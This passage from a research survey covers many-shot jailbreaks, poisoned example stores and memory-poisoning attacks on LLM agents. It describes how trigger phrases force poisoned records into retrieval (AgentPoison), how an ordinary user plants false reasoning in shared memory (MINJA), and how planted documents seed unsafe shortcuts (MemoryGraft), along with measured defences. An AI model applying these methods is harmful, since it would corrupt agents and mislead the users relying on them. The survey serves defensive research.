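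The researchers then trained models against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations followed by a harmless response. When they tested the supervised version with up to 30 demonstrations, C had risen again while a was about the same. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result. They note that raising C may be enough for a product that limits prompt length, since the number of examples an attacker needs grows quickly. However, combining the examples with a different jailbreak (a trick for getting round safety training) reduced that number again.

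In the same experiments, demonstrations of good behaviour no longer made good behaviour more likely after targeted training, presumably because the model already behaved that way. Harmful demonstrations still had their full effect on the slope. Under these conditions, a developer gains little from building a store of safe examples, while an attacker still gains from adding harmful ones. This fits the clean trials, where safety-trained models showed smaller gains.

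The topic of the examples also mattered. Anil and colleagues tried to get deceptive responses from Claude 2.0 using examples of other kinds of misuse. Examples drawn from all the other categories worked as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed, so a narrow set of bad examples did not make the model misbehave generally. Narrow fine-tuning can have broader effects, although Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that these effects were strongest on prompts that resembled the training data.

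Anil and colleagues studied models that are now several generations old and found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples. It would be a mistake to extend that trend to today's models, because their developers have known about the attack since 2024 and have had time to train against it.

### Harmless examples mixed with harmful ones

A retriever is unlikely to return a hundred records that are all harmful, so Dai and Patel varied the mix of harmful and harmless examples, using up to 128 per prompt. Every example paired a request with a helpful answer, and the harmful examples were those with harmful requests. Each prompt ended with one of 1,404 harmful queries, and each query was run with two random selections of examples. A classifier labelled any response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so the compliance rates may include answers that are useless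 to an attacker.

The experiments tested what the model learns from a prompt that mixes harmless and harmful examples. Both kinds should have the same effect if the model learns only that the assistant helps, while harmless examples should have no effect if it learns only from the harmful ones. The results showed that the two kinds are not interchangeable, though in GPT-OSS-20B, the most resistant model, the evidence came mostly from prompts with 32 or more examples.

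To separate the effects, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1),

where H and B are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples dilute the harmful ones, and a positive β₂ means that they amplify them. The third column below converts β₂ into the effect of going from no harmless examples to 31. The last column gives the gap between the most and least harmful order in prompts with 32 examples of each kind.

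| Model | Compliance with no examples | Odds of compliance after adding 31 harmless examples | Gap between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | about half | 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | about half | 19 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | no clear change | 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | about 12% higher | 1–2 points |

In Llama, dilution with harmless examples sometimes outweighed the effect of the harmful ones. With 64 examples, a quarter of them harmful, the model complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. When half were harmful it complied 7 points more often, and when three quarters were harmful, 17 points more. The trends were similar whether the harmless examples were ordinary chat, harmless questions that sound risky, or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. This makes it unlikely that the models were responding only to the topic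 or length of the examples.

The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is less certain. Its p-value was 0.011, but the regression treated about 42,000 responses as independent observations even though they reused the same 1,404 queries. More importantly, examples of either kind had little effect on this model. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained it against long runs of harmful demonstrations, though they could not check this.

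The Bayesian account can fit every row of the table. If harmless help is equally likely from a permissive assistant and a careful one, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds of compliance unchanged, as in OLMo. If it is more typical of a careful assistant, it lowers those odds, as in Gemma and Llama. If the model treats all helpfulness alike, it raises them. But the account doesn't predict which of these will happen in a given model, so a developer still has to test.

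Whether harmless examples increase harmful compliance appears to depend on the model's training. Dai and Patel compared copies of OLMo that its developers published from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples clearly increased harmful compliance, and 31 of them raised the odds by about 38%, by the same conversion as in the table. The effect disappeared after DPO and did not return after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which also lowered compliance overall. One plausible explanation is that DPO's preference pairs taught the model to distinguish being helpful from being willing to help with anything. However, the experiment covers a single model family and compares whole training stages, so something else in the DPO data may be responsible.

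Dai and Patel also found that a model can copy the form of an example without copying its behaviour. They gave every demonstrated answer the same opening word. Llama used that opening in 86.9% of its refusals, copying the format while rejecting the content. Gemma almost never used a demonstrated opening when it refused. A developer who sees a model following the style of its stored examples can't infer that it will also follow them on safety.

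Every example in the experiment showed the assistant complying. The dilution it measured came from ordinary helpful examples, so anyone building a store can't use the result to estimate the effect of mixing bad records with deliberate refusals.

### The position of the last example

In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, compliance was highest when the harmful examples came immediately before the final request and lowest when harmless ones separated them from it. Whether the harmful examples came at the very beginning or in the middle made almost no difference. When only 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if those 16 came last, and with 22–32% in the other orders. The low end of that range is close to its rate with no examples.

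The pattern did not always hold. When 48 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often if the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than if all the harmful ones came last (68.3%). Alternating still placed many harmful examples near the request.

A defender can also use the last position. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) proposed adding one fixed example to the end of every prompt, after the user's request. The example is a typical harmful request and an explicit refusal. They used the same example for all the models and attacks they tested. The table gives attack success rates for many-shot prompts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

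| Model | No defence | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The effect depended almost entirely on where the refusal was placed. On Llama, the same refusal reduced the success rate only to 58.0% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar two years earlier, when refusal examples at the start of a 205-example attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%, while written warnings both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%.

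The defence made the models only a little less useful in these tests. Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set of harmless requests and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and long documents fell only slightly.

Chen and colleagues label this comparison of defended and undefended models as using 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere they report that undefended Llama reached 63.5% with 64 examples, and that undefended Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at the longest length. The defended rates stayed below about 4% from 32 to 256 examples, so the defence seems to work, but how much it helps at 32 examples is unclear. The tests also used existing attacks, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who knows that a refusal will follow the request and writes the prompt to neutralise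 it.

Chen and colleagues explain the result by treating each example as a small, temporary fine-tuning step. They observed that a model's internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily towards the region for harmless requests as the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16. Their derivation treats this shift as the sum of many small training steps, and the final refusal as a large step back. However, it relies on an approximation that holds only for small steps, and the sum has no term for an example's position. These models also process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can affect only what the model computes next, not its representation of the request. The refusal may instead act as a very strong recent pattern for the model to follow. That would also fit Dai and Patel's order effects, and the practical result holds under either explanation.

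### Results on newer models

Recent evidence on the most capable models is more limited, and some of it concerns the filters around them. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extended the Bayesian account to prompts that combine text with other media. In seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5, attack success rose with both the number of harmful demonstrations and their share of the prompt, while harmless demonstrations acted as evidence in the other direction. The general pattern from older models therefore held in much newer ones, at least for this kind of prompt.

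In November 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reported a success rate of 0% for 256-example prompts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because filters in OpenAI's interface rejected the prompts before the model could answer. This is reassuring for users of the service, but it doesn't show how the model itself would respond. Such filters may also be of limited help to a developer with an example store, because a prompt with hundreds of harmful exchanges is conspicuous, whereas one altered record among a few normal ones might look like ordinary business text.

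### Prompts with three to ten examples

A store that returns only a handful of records is a poor way to carry out a classic many-shot override on an openly harmful request. Five demonstrations did not work on Claude 2.0, and in the starting case of the invented power law, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.6% with three examples and 4% with ten. A model with extra training against the attack would be even harder to override.

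A handful of examples can still have some effect. With only four in the prompt, the proportion of harmful ones made a statistically significant difference to compliance in three of Dai and Patel's four models, all except GPT-OSS-20B. The test had 2,808 responses for each mixture, enough to detect quite small differences, so the effect may be small.

Dilution is less reassuring in a small prompt. If the retriever returns three records and all three are near-duplicates planted by an attacker, no harmless examples remain to counteract them. If only one is planted, its influence may depend on its position. Han's order, which puts the best match last, would give a well-matched planted record the most influential position. Changing the order is easy, and the results on position suggest that developers should reserve the last position for an example that somebody has checked. No experiment here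 tested that policy with a real retriever, and moving the best match earlier might also make good examples less useful.

The number of examples is also a crude measure of how much evidence they contain. Xie and colleagues' proof gives more weight to longer examples, and in Arora and colleagues' artificial data, models learned faster from longer ones. Dai and Patel cut every example to 2,000 characters. An agent's record of a past task can be much longer and contain dozens of actions that follow the same bad pattern, so ten such records might be stronger evidence than ten short questions and answers.

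Retrieved examples are also more relevant to the request than those in most of these experiments. Anil and colleagues' attack failed when the examples came from one narrow topic and the request came from another. A similarity retriever largely avoids this mismatch. If relevance strengthens each example's effect, curves based on randomly chosen examples will underestimate the effect of a small, well-matched set.

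The most important difference between these experiments and an example store is the prior, meaning how likely the model is to show a behaviour before it sees any examples. Nearly all the experiments tested responses or attitudes that safety training had made unlikely, which is why an attacker needed so many examples. Much of what could go wrong in a store involves behaviour that safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse, such as sending a refund without asking for an order number when the shop's rules require one. Suppose the assistant would skip that check 30% of the time without any examples, and each bad example doubles the odds. One example raises the probability to 46% and two raise it to 63%. Bigelow and colleagues' tests on traits that models already accept fairly readily, such as an interest in science, are consistent with this, since in some cases the probability rose more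 sharply or levelled off sooner. A developer who tests a store only with openly dangerous requests is therefore testing only the behaviour that safety training protects best.

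## Experiments on selecting and corrupting examples

The override experiments put chosen examples directly into the prompt, whereas a bad record in a store has an effect only when the retriever selects it. Its effect therefore depends on how often it is selected as well as on what it contains. How the retriever selects examples matters more than the share of bad records in the store.

### How often a bad record reaches the prompt

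Suppose an attacker has planted 10 poisoned records in a store of 10,000, and each prompt contains four examples (k = 4). If software picks the examples at random, the chance that a prompt contains at least one poisoned record is

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ = 1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%,

where m is the number of poisoned records and N is the size of the store. That is one prompt in 250, and the poisoned record will nearly always appear beside three clean ones. Fewer than one prompt in a trillion would contain four poisoned records.

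Similarity search removes this protection. If all ten records describe blenders that stopped working, in the words customers tend to use, they may outrank every clean record when somebody asks about a broken blender. Almost every prompt on that topic would then contain a poisoned example, and many would contain four. If 1% of customers ask about broken blenders, only about 1% of all prompts are affected, but these are the ones the attacker cares about. Meanwhile, an audit would correctly report that 99.9% of the store is clean. (Some attacks on agents go further and use trigger phrases to force retrieval.)

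Clean records in the prompt seem to offer some protection against a poisoned one. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave a model labelled records of past network traffic to help it classify new traffic. Instructions hidden in a retrieved record flipped 35–55% of the labels when the model received only that record, but 0.6–2.4% when it received several. The system performed poorly even without an attack, scoring 0.27 on a measure of accuracy where a conventional classifier scored 0.68, so the exact rates may not carry over to better systems. Still, the difference gives an attacker a reason to plant a cluster of records instead of one.

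A bad example in the prompt may also do more harm when it is similar to the query. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced a random portion of the answers in an example store with wrong ones. Because the wrong answers were placed at random, both selection methods should have returned them at about the same rate. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave exactly the right output on GeoQuery, a task in which the model turns geography questions into database queries.

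| Wrong answers in the store | Random examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 44.2% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| 60% | 14.1% | 10.0% |

On GeoQuery, similarity search was much better than random selection with a clean store and worse with a heavily corrupted one. This result was extreme, as similarity search stayed slightly ahead on the other five datasets. The wrong answers here also came from an unrelated task. When GPT-4 wrote plausible wrong answers instead, similarity search scored 34.9% at the highest error rate, compared with 26.3% for random selection. In two classification tasks, however, Gao and colleagues found that wrong labels barely affected random selection but clearly reduced accuracy under similarity search. This gives some support to the previous section's worry that relevance strengthens an example's effect.

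The remedy compares each retrieved record with its nearest neighbours. If the model assigns the record's text an unusually low probability compared with theirs, the method replaces the record with a more typical neighbour. On SCIQ, a set of science questions, this raised the score from 29.3% to 48.1% when 60% of the answers were wrong. The method assumes that most neighbours are correct, and its benefit nearly vanished when 90% of the answers were wrong. Ten planted records on one topic could make most neighbours wrong for that topic, even in a store that is almost entirely clean.

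### Early attacks on demonstrations

Researchers first attacked the examples without involving a retriever. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced advICL, which makes small typos and word swaps in the examples but leaves their labels and the test input alone. It tries different edits and keeps those that most reduce the model's probability of giving the correct answer. On DBpedia, a topic classification task, it made 59.4% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers wrong when the prompt had one example and 97.7% when it had eight. The attacker could edit every example, so a longer prompt offered more text to tamper with, and the result is not evidence that adding clean examples is dangerous.

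*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests ICLPoison, an attack on the pool from which software draws examples at random. ICLPoison changes up to five words, characters or tokens in each example to disturb the model's internal activity as much as possible, but leaves the labels correct. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, poisoning the whole pool cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 88.6% to 18.5%. Giving the examples random labels only cut it to 82.1%. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, by about 10%.

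When He and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the pool, accuracy fell by just over 7 points, and when they poisoned a fifth, it fell by 15. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the share of bad records, as expected if software picks examples at random. If it picks them by similarity search, the share of bad records in the whole pool predicts the damage much less well. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes another attack from this period, ICLAttack, which hides triggers in examples or prompts to force a response the attacker has chosen.

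### Retrieval under three kinds of attack

The most thorough controlled comparison of random and retrieved examples under attack comes from Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*. They used six classification datasets, mostly with LLaMA-2-7B and eight examples per prompt. Their retrievers were BM25 and two embedding models, SBERT and Instructor. They tested three kinds of attack:

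- changes to the test input, such as typos and synonyms;
- changes to the examples in the prompt, either through advICL's small edits or by swapping their labels;
- changes to the store, in which unrelated news text replaced half of the examples.

They define the attack success rate as a relative loss of accuracy:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

For example, advICL lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.7% to 61.5% with random examples, a rate of 33.6%. What a rate means depends on the task. SST-2 has two labels, so a model that fell from 92.7% to the 50% expected from guessing would show a rate of 46%. A rate near 100% means the attack made the model wrong on nearly every example.

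When inputs were altered, the best retriever reduced attack success by 4.87 percentage points compared with random examples, averaged over the six datasets. When the examples were altered, Yu and colleagues report that retrieval raised attack success by 2%. This second result is less consistent. Averaged over all three attacks on the examples, the rate rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points with the embedding retrievers but fell slightly with BM25. The table compares attack success rates for random examples and those chosen by SBERT on SST-2 and on RTE, where the model decides whether a short passage supports a statement.

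| Attack | SST-2, random | SST-2, retrieved | RTE, random | RTE, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and word swaps in the input (TextBugger) | 37.3% | 33.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Word swaps in the input that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 68.4% | 56.3% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Small edits to the examples (advICL) | 33.6% | 27.2% | 14.3% | 27.5% |
| Swapped labels | 92.3% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
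| Swapped labels, with the same number of each label | 63.0% | 66.8% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Irrelevant text in half of the store | 1.7% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 15.5% |

Against advICL, retrieval helped on SST-2 but nearly doubled the attack's success on RTE. Instructor gave almost the same pattern. One possible reason is that similar wording is a poor guide to the answer in RTE. In one prompt that Yu and colleagues print, all four retrieved examples have the same statement as the test case, that maglev trains are in commercial use, but their passages differ, and two of the answers are true and two false. When an attacker changed "used" to "utilize" in the test statement, the model's answer changed from false to true. Examples this close to the test case may draw the model's attention to the wording when the answer depends on the passage.

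An attack on the examples can be just as small. In another RTE prompt, the attacker changed Slovenia's population in one example's statement from 5.5 million to 5.5 billion. The statement was false before and after the edit, so its label remained correct. Yet the model changed its answer to the test question, which was about a dispute over territorial waters.

Retrieval sometimes provided a lot of protection. On TREC, a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, an attack that swapped labels but kept the same number of each had a success rate of 40.6% with random examples and 10.0% with examples retrieved by SBERT. This difference may partly be an artefact of the attack's rules, because exchanging labels among the eight retrieved questions changes nothing if they all have the same label.

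These attacks on examples are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a real store. The attacker edited the examples for a particular test input and could see how each edit affected the model's probabilities. Someone who can only write to the store has to guess what users will ask and get the retriever to return the altered record. Edits made by advICL for one model also failed to transfer to others, although most of the other attacks transferred with success rates of 15–40%. Success also depends heavily on which edits are permitted. The original advICL experiments reached 100% on RTE with LLaMA-7B and eight random examples, compared with 14.3% here, where Yu and colleagues used a newer model, limited how much text the attacker could change, and protected the passages from editing.

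It is debatable whether a model that follows swapped labels has failed, because in-context learning is supposed to let examples redefine a task, and consistently reversed labels could be a legitimate instruction to reverse them. When Yu and colleagues gave 100 RTE questions to students, swapped labels lowered accuracy from 88% to 63%, while changes to the input's wording lowered it by only about 3 points on average. Label swaps therefore affect people too, though much less than the model. For a developer, it hardly matters whether the model has failed or followed a legitimate instruction, because the model cannot identify who wrote the labels.

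A method that relied more directly on neighbours did much worse. It combined the model's own prediction with the labels of the closest stored examples, which had a weight of only 20%. The advICL attack succeeded against this method 77.2% of the time on average, compared with 24.1% against randomly chosen examples.

### Irrelevant records and a defence that adds attacked ones

Replacing half of the store with irrelevant text did little harm. The average attack success rate was 4.0% with random examples and 4.8–6.4% with retrieved ones. A retriever can usually avoid irrelevant records, but random selection would have put about four of them in each prompt. The models must therefore have been able to ignore them too, perhaps because the remaining examples still made the task clear. The slightly larger loss with retrieval makes sense because the store had fewer close matches left.

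A store can therefore lose half of its useful records with little effect on accuracy, while ten bad records in a store of 10,000 could take over every prompt on one topic. A developer who monitors only the overall share of bad records would worry more about the first store, even though the second could be the more dangerous one.

Yu and colleagues also used retrieval to defend against altered inputs. Their method, DARD, adds attacked examples to the store with their correct labels, so that a user's misspelled or reworded request may retrieve a similarly altered example. They took 7,293 examples from RTE, attacked them with three methods, and added the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model. They allowed only one version of each original example in a prompt. Without this rule, variants of the same few examples filled the prompt and made the model less accurate and less robust.

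The table shows average success rates for the three attacks on RTE inputs. The undefended figures for SBERT and Instructor are averages of the separate results for each attack.

| Method | Without DARD | With DARD |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning the model on attacked examples gave a rate of 60.5%, so the best version of DARD was about as robust without changing any weights. The fine-tuned model was more accurate on clean inputs, at 77.2% compared with at most 74.4% for DARD. Neither method made the model dependable, however. Under BERT-Attack, the model using DARD with SBERT answered only about 20% of the true-or-false questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The test used the same three attack methods that had produced the extra examples, and it covered neither other datasets nor poisoned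 stores. DARD can therefore prepare a model for familiar kinds of altered input without retraining, but these results give no evidence that a store can withstand bad records.

### Failures that need no attacker

Correct examples can also mislead a model. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, rewrote examples and updated their labels wherever the meaning changed. For instance, they turned "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" into "I can't say", and changed the label from positive to negative. They distinguish an example's correctness from its usefulness, which they define as

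usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it.

A correct example can make a model less accurate, depending on the other examples and on what users ask. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary film reviews was 96.4% with 32 unedited examples. It fell to 94.7% when edited examples replaced a random 16 of them, 88.2% with 24 replaced, 72.9% with 28 and 56.9% with all 32. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0% when all the examples were edited. Replacing reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", had only a mild effect. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited examples contained so many negations that the models treated reversal as part of the task.

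Most of the damage to Llama-2-7B came after the researchers had replaced three quarters of the examples, so keeping a few ordinary reviews in the prompt prevented much of it. A similarity retriever might not supply those reviews, since the edited reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals and BM25 returned 93% of the same top eight after the edits. If a store gained many records from one unusual source, the retriever could fill a prompt with them even though every record was correct. A correctness check wouldn't detect the problem, and an attacker could exploit it without writing anything false. However, the researchers chose examples without a retriever, so nobody has measured how often this would happen in practice.

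The effect was much smaller in recent large models. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected on film reviews, although their smaller versions still lost accuracy when most of the examples were edited. On hard logic problems, adding distracting facts to the examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9%, but Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%. A developer with a strong current model probably needn't worry much about this failure, but many products use small models to save money.

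Training a model to use its store of examples brings a different risk. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion weights with up to five solved examples before each training task. The tasks were mainly translation, writing database queries and converting requests into a formal language. In one version, a retriever chose the examples most similar to the task, and in another the examples were random.

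Models trained with random examples learned to ignore them, and gained little even from a near match. Models trained with retrieved neighbours could use a near match, but in most settings they did worse when the store had nothing similar. They also copied more from the examples. Training only on relevant examples does little to teach a model when to disregard one. To test for copying, the researchers shuffled the answers so that an example closely matching the request had the wrong answer, then measured how much the model's output overlapped with answers that belonged to other inputs.

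Malu and colleagues fixed much of this by varying the training prompts. Some prompts had similar examples, some had random ones, and others had one similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the request with the correct answer, so that the model would learn to use very close matches. The resulting models performed well whether or not the store had a close match, and copied less.

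The increase in copying was modest, the shuffled prompts were deliberately unrealistic, and the researchers didn't try to poison a store. The result still matters for the combined approach, which did best in the clean trials and used fine-tuning to teach a model when to look up safety rules. That fine-tuning should probably include irrelevant and misleading records, because a model trained only with a reliable store may rely on it too much.

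### From labels to refusals and open-ended answers

In most of these attacks, the model chooses from a few labels, which makes success easy to measure and allows thousands of tests. The results apply most directly to systems that make similar decisions, such as a guard model or the part of a refund assistant that approves or declines claims. If either learns from stored decisions, swapped labels are a realistic threat.

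The same results probably overstate the danger for openly harmful requests. Safety training does not teach a model to label a film review "positive", so the examples may have only a weak preference to overcome, as they may with a shop's refund rules. Label tests are therefore a better guide to how models handle borderline requests and a developer's own rules than to how they handle requests that nearly every safety-trained model refuses.

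The scoring also matters. In a label test, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, and with only two labels, confusing the model is often enough to cause one. An attacker who wants an assistant to send money to a particular card needs one specific wrong action, which confusion alone is unlikely to produce.

In other ways, label tests can understate the risk, because a label carries almost no content, while a written response can contain a false fact, a command or a card number for the model to copy. Gao and colleagues show how easily a model can copy an example's answer. They asked Llama 2 7B for the smallest unit of living things, after an example question about the smallest unit of an organ. When the example's answer was "Cells", the model answered "Cells". When they changed it to "Earth", the model answered "Earth", even though the text accompanying the question stated the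 correct answer. An agent's record of a past task contains far more for the model to copy than a one-word answer.

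## Attack tests on agents that reuse stored experience

When an agent saves records of its own tasks, an attacker can get a bad record into memory without touching the database. Tests of attacks on memory differ most in what they allow the attacker to do: edit the store directly, ask questions like any other user, or leave text where the agent will read it. All three methods have worked in simulations, but success rates vary widely and depend heavily on what else the memory contains.

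### Writing directly to the store

The most privileged attacker can edit the store. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also lets this attacker inspect the retriever's embedding model. Each planted record pairs a normal request with a harmful response, and the request includes a short trigger phrase. A program searches for a phrase that moves any request containing it into a separate region of the embedding space, far from ordinary requests and close to the planted records. When a later request contains the phrase, the retriever returns the planted records and the agent imitates them. Requests without the phrase retrieve ordinary records, so the agent works normally for almost everyone.

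The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that looks up health records. (The question-answering store held Wikipedia passages rather than past tasks.) These are the results for GPT-3.5 with one of the study's two types of retriever:

| Agent | Poisoned records | Every retrieved record poisoned | Harmful action after retrieval | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
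| Driving | 20 in about 23,000 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% |
| Question answering | 4 in about 10,000 | 65.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| Health records | 2 in about 700 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% |

Averaged over two language models and both types of retriever, the three rates were 81.2%, 59.4% and 62.6%. The last is higher than the product of the first two, 48%. Part of the gap may arise because a mixture of clean and poisoned records can also mislead an agent, but this can't explain all of it. In one version of the health-record agent, built on Llama 3, every retrieved record was poisoned in every test, and the agent took the planted action 21.5% of the time, yet its end-to-end rate was 65.6%. This agent handled only 37.7% of requests correctly before the attack, so some of its ordinary mistakes may have been counted as successful attacks.

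The health-record agent originally had four records. Almost every attack method worked well against such a small store, so Chen and colleagues added 700 records to make the test harder. But a large store did not guarantee safety. In a further experiment, the retriever returned a single planted record in 62.0% of cases on average, while accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

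Besides write access, the attack requires the trigger to appear in the victim's request, which is a demanding condition. An attacker who can't alter other people's requests would need a trigger phrase that those people happen to type.

### Asking questions as an ordinary user

Dong and colleagues' attack, MINJA, requires neither privilege. The attacker has only a normal user's access to an agent whose users all share one memory, and tries to make the agent respond to questions about one thing, such as a patient, with answers about another.

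A plain question about the first patient would never lead the agent to the second patient's data, so the attacker adds a false explanation of why it should look there. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, answers accordingly, and saves the question and reasoning together. The attacker then asks again with part of the explanation removed, and the agent retrieves its earlier record and fills in the missing part. After a few rounds the question looks normal, but the saved reasoning still contains the false explanation. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the retriever returns these records, and the agent copies the reasoning and fetches the second patient's data.

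In-context learning therefore helps the attacker both write the poisoned records and make the agent act on them. Each row of the table covers nine pairs of a victim item and its replacement.

| Agent and change | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III), patient swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU), medication swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
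| Online shopping, product swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, product swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answer shifted | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answer shifted | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. Although newer, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on the shopping task, perhaps because it followed the retrieved examples more faithfully. The two models did equally well on the multiple-choice questions. The attack barely affected unrelated requests to the health and shopping agents, but the multiple-choice agent lost 10 points of accuracy.

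The health and multiple-choice agents saved every task. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged successful, which is a weak safeguard when the user is the attacker.

These stores were small and heavily poisoned. The health-record agent began with four records and the others with none. For each pair, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones, except for the multiple-choice agent, where they mixed 10 with 30. Even if each attack question added only one record, more than a fifth of the store was poisoned, compared with less than 0.3% in the tests of AgentPoison.

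### Leaving text for the agent to read

An attacker may not need an account. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid their attack in a document of the kind that accompanies a software project. The target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The agent reads the document and runs the code inside it, which builds an example store and saves it where later sessions will load it. The store contained 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records presented skipping validation, uploading data to an outside server, and other unsafe shortcuts as safe and proven practice.

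For 12 everyday requests, the retriever supplied 48 records to the prompt, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store. The retriever combined the top three matches from BM25 with the top three from embedding search, so a poisoned record had to rank in the top three on only one of them. The attack needed no trigger because the poisoned records resembled common requests. Srivastava and He say that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval, so the share of tasks on which it did so is unknown.

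The set-up favours the attacker in two ways. First, the agent runs code from a document that nobody has checked, and anyone who can exploit this has quicker ways to cause harm than poisoning the agent's records. Second, the attacker's code also supplied the 100 ordinary records, so the poisoned ones never had to compete with records of real work.

### Memories that already contain clean records

MINJA's best-known success rates, over 95% for injection and over 70% for the attack, also come from stores with little history. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent with and without earlier records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent already held six legitimate records, four of them general health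 questions and two about the victim patient, attack success fell to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to 0% on Llama.

The attack failed at a different point in each model. In GPT-4o-mini, the poisoned records mostly didn't reach the prompt. The retriever ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, and returned the best three. A short, clean question about the same patient needs fewer changes than one with a false explanation attached, so the clean records usually won. In Llama, the agent accepted nearly all the poisoned records into memory but didn't act on them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model followed the correct examples instead. (They report an "injection success rate" for both models, but they seem to use it for retrieval in one and for storage in the other.)

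The attack succeeded again when the agent retrieved more records. All figures in this table are for a memory with the six earlier records, followed by four attack questions.

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

The retriever had to return ten records from a memory that held about ten, so it returned nearly everything, including the poisoned content. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a larger k is not automatically safer. Dash and colleagues found more generally that the generous saving and retrieval that help an agent with long tasks also give attackers more opportunities.

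The drop from 62% to under 7% comes from a very small experiment, with one pair of patients, one test question and 50 wordings of the attack. With 50 trials, every rate would be a multiple of 2%, so a figure such as 6.67% must come from some other number of trials. The attack was also weaker than the original MINJA attack. The main comparison used only two attack questions, and in the paper's example both still contain the false explanation. The full version of MINJA later removes that explanation, which would leave a poisoned question about as short as a clean one. Edit distance exaggerates the difference between poisoned and clean questions because it penalises every extra character, while the original experiments used embeddings.

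Dong and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea, varying the number of unrelated ordinary questions between 25 and 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping task. They suggest that the MIMIC-III questions were short and so similar across patients that records about other people displaced the poisoned ones. Clean records seem to protect an agent mainly when they are retrieved in place of poisoned ones.

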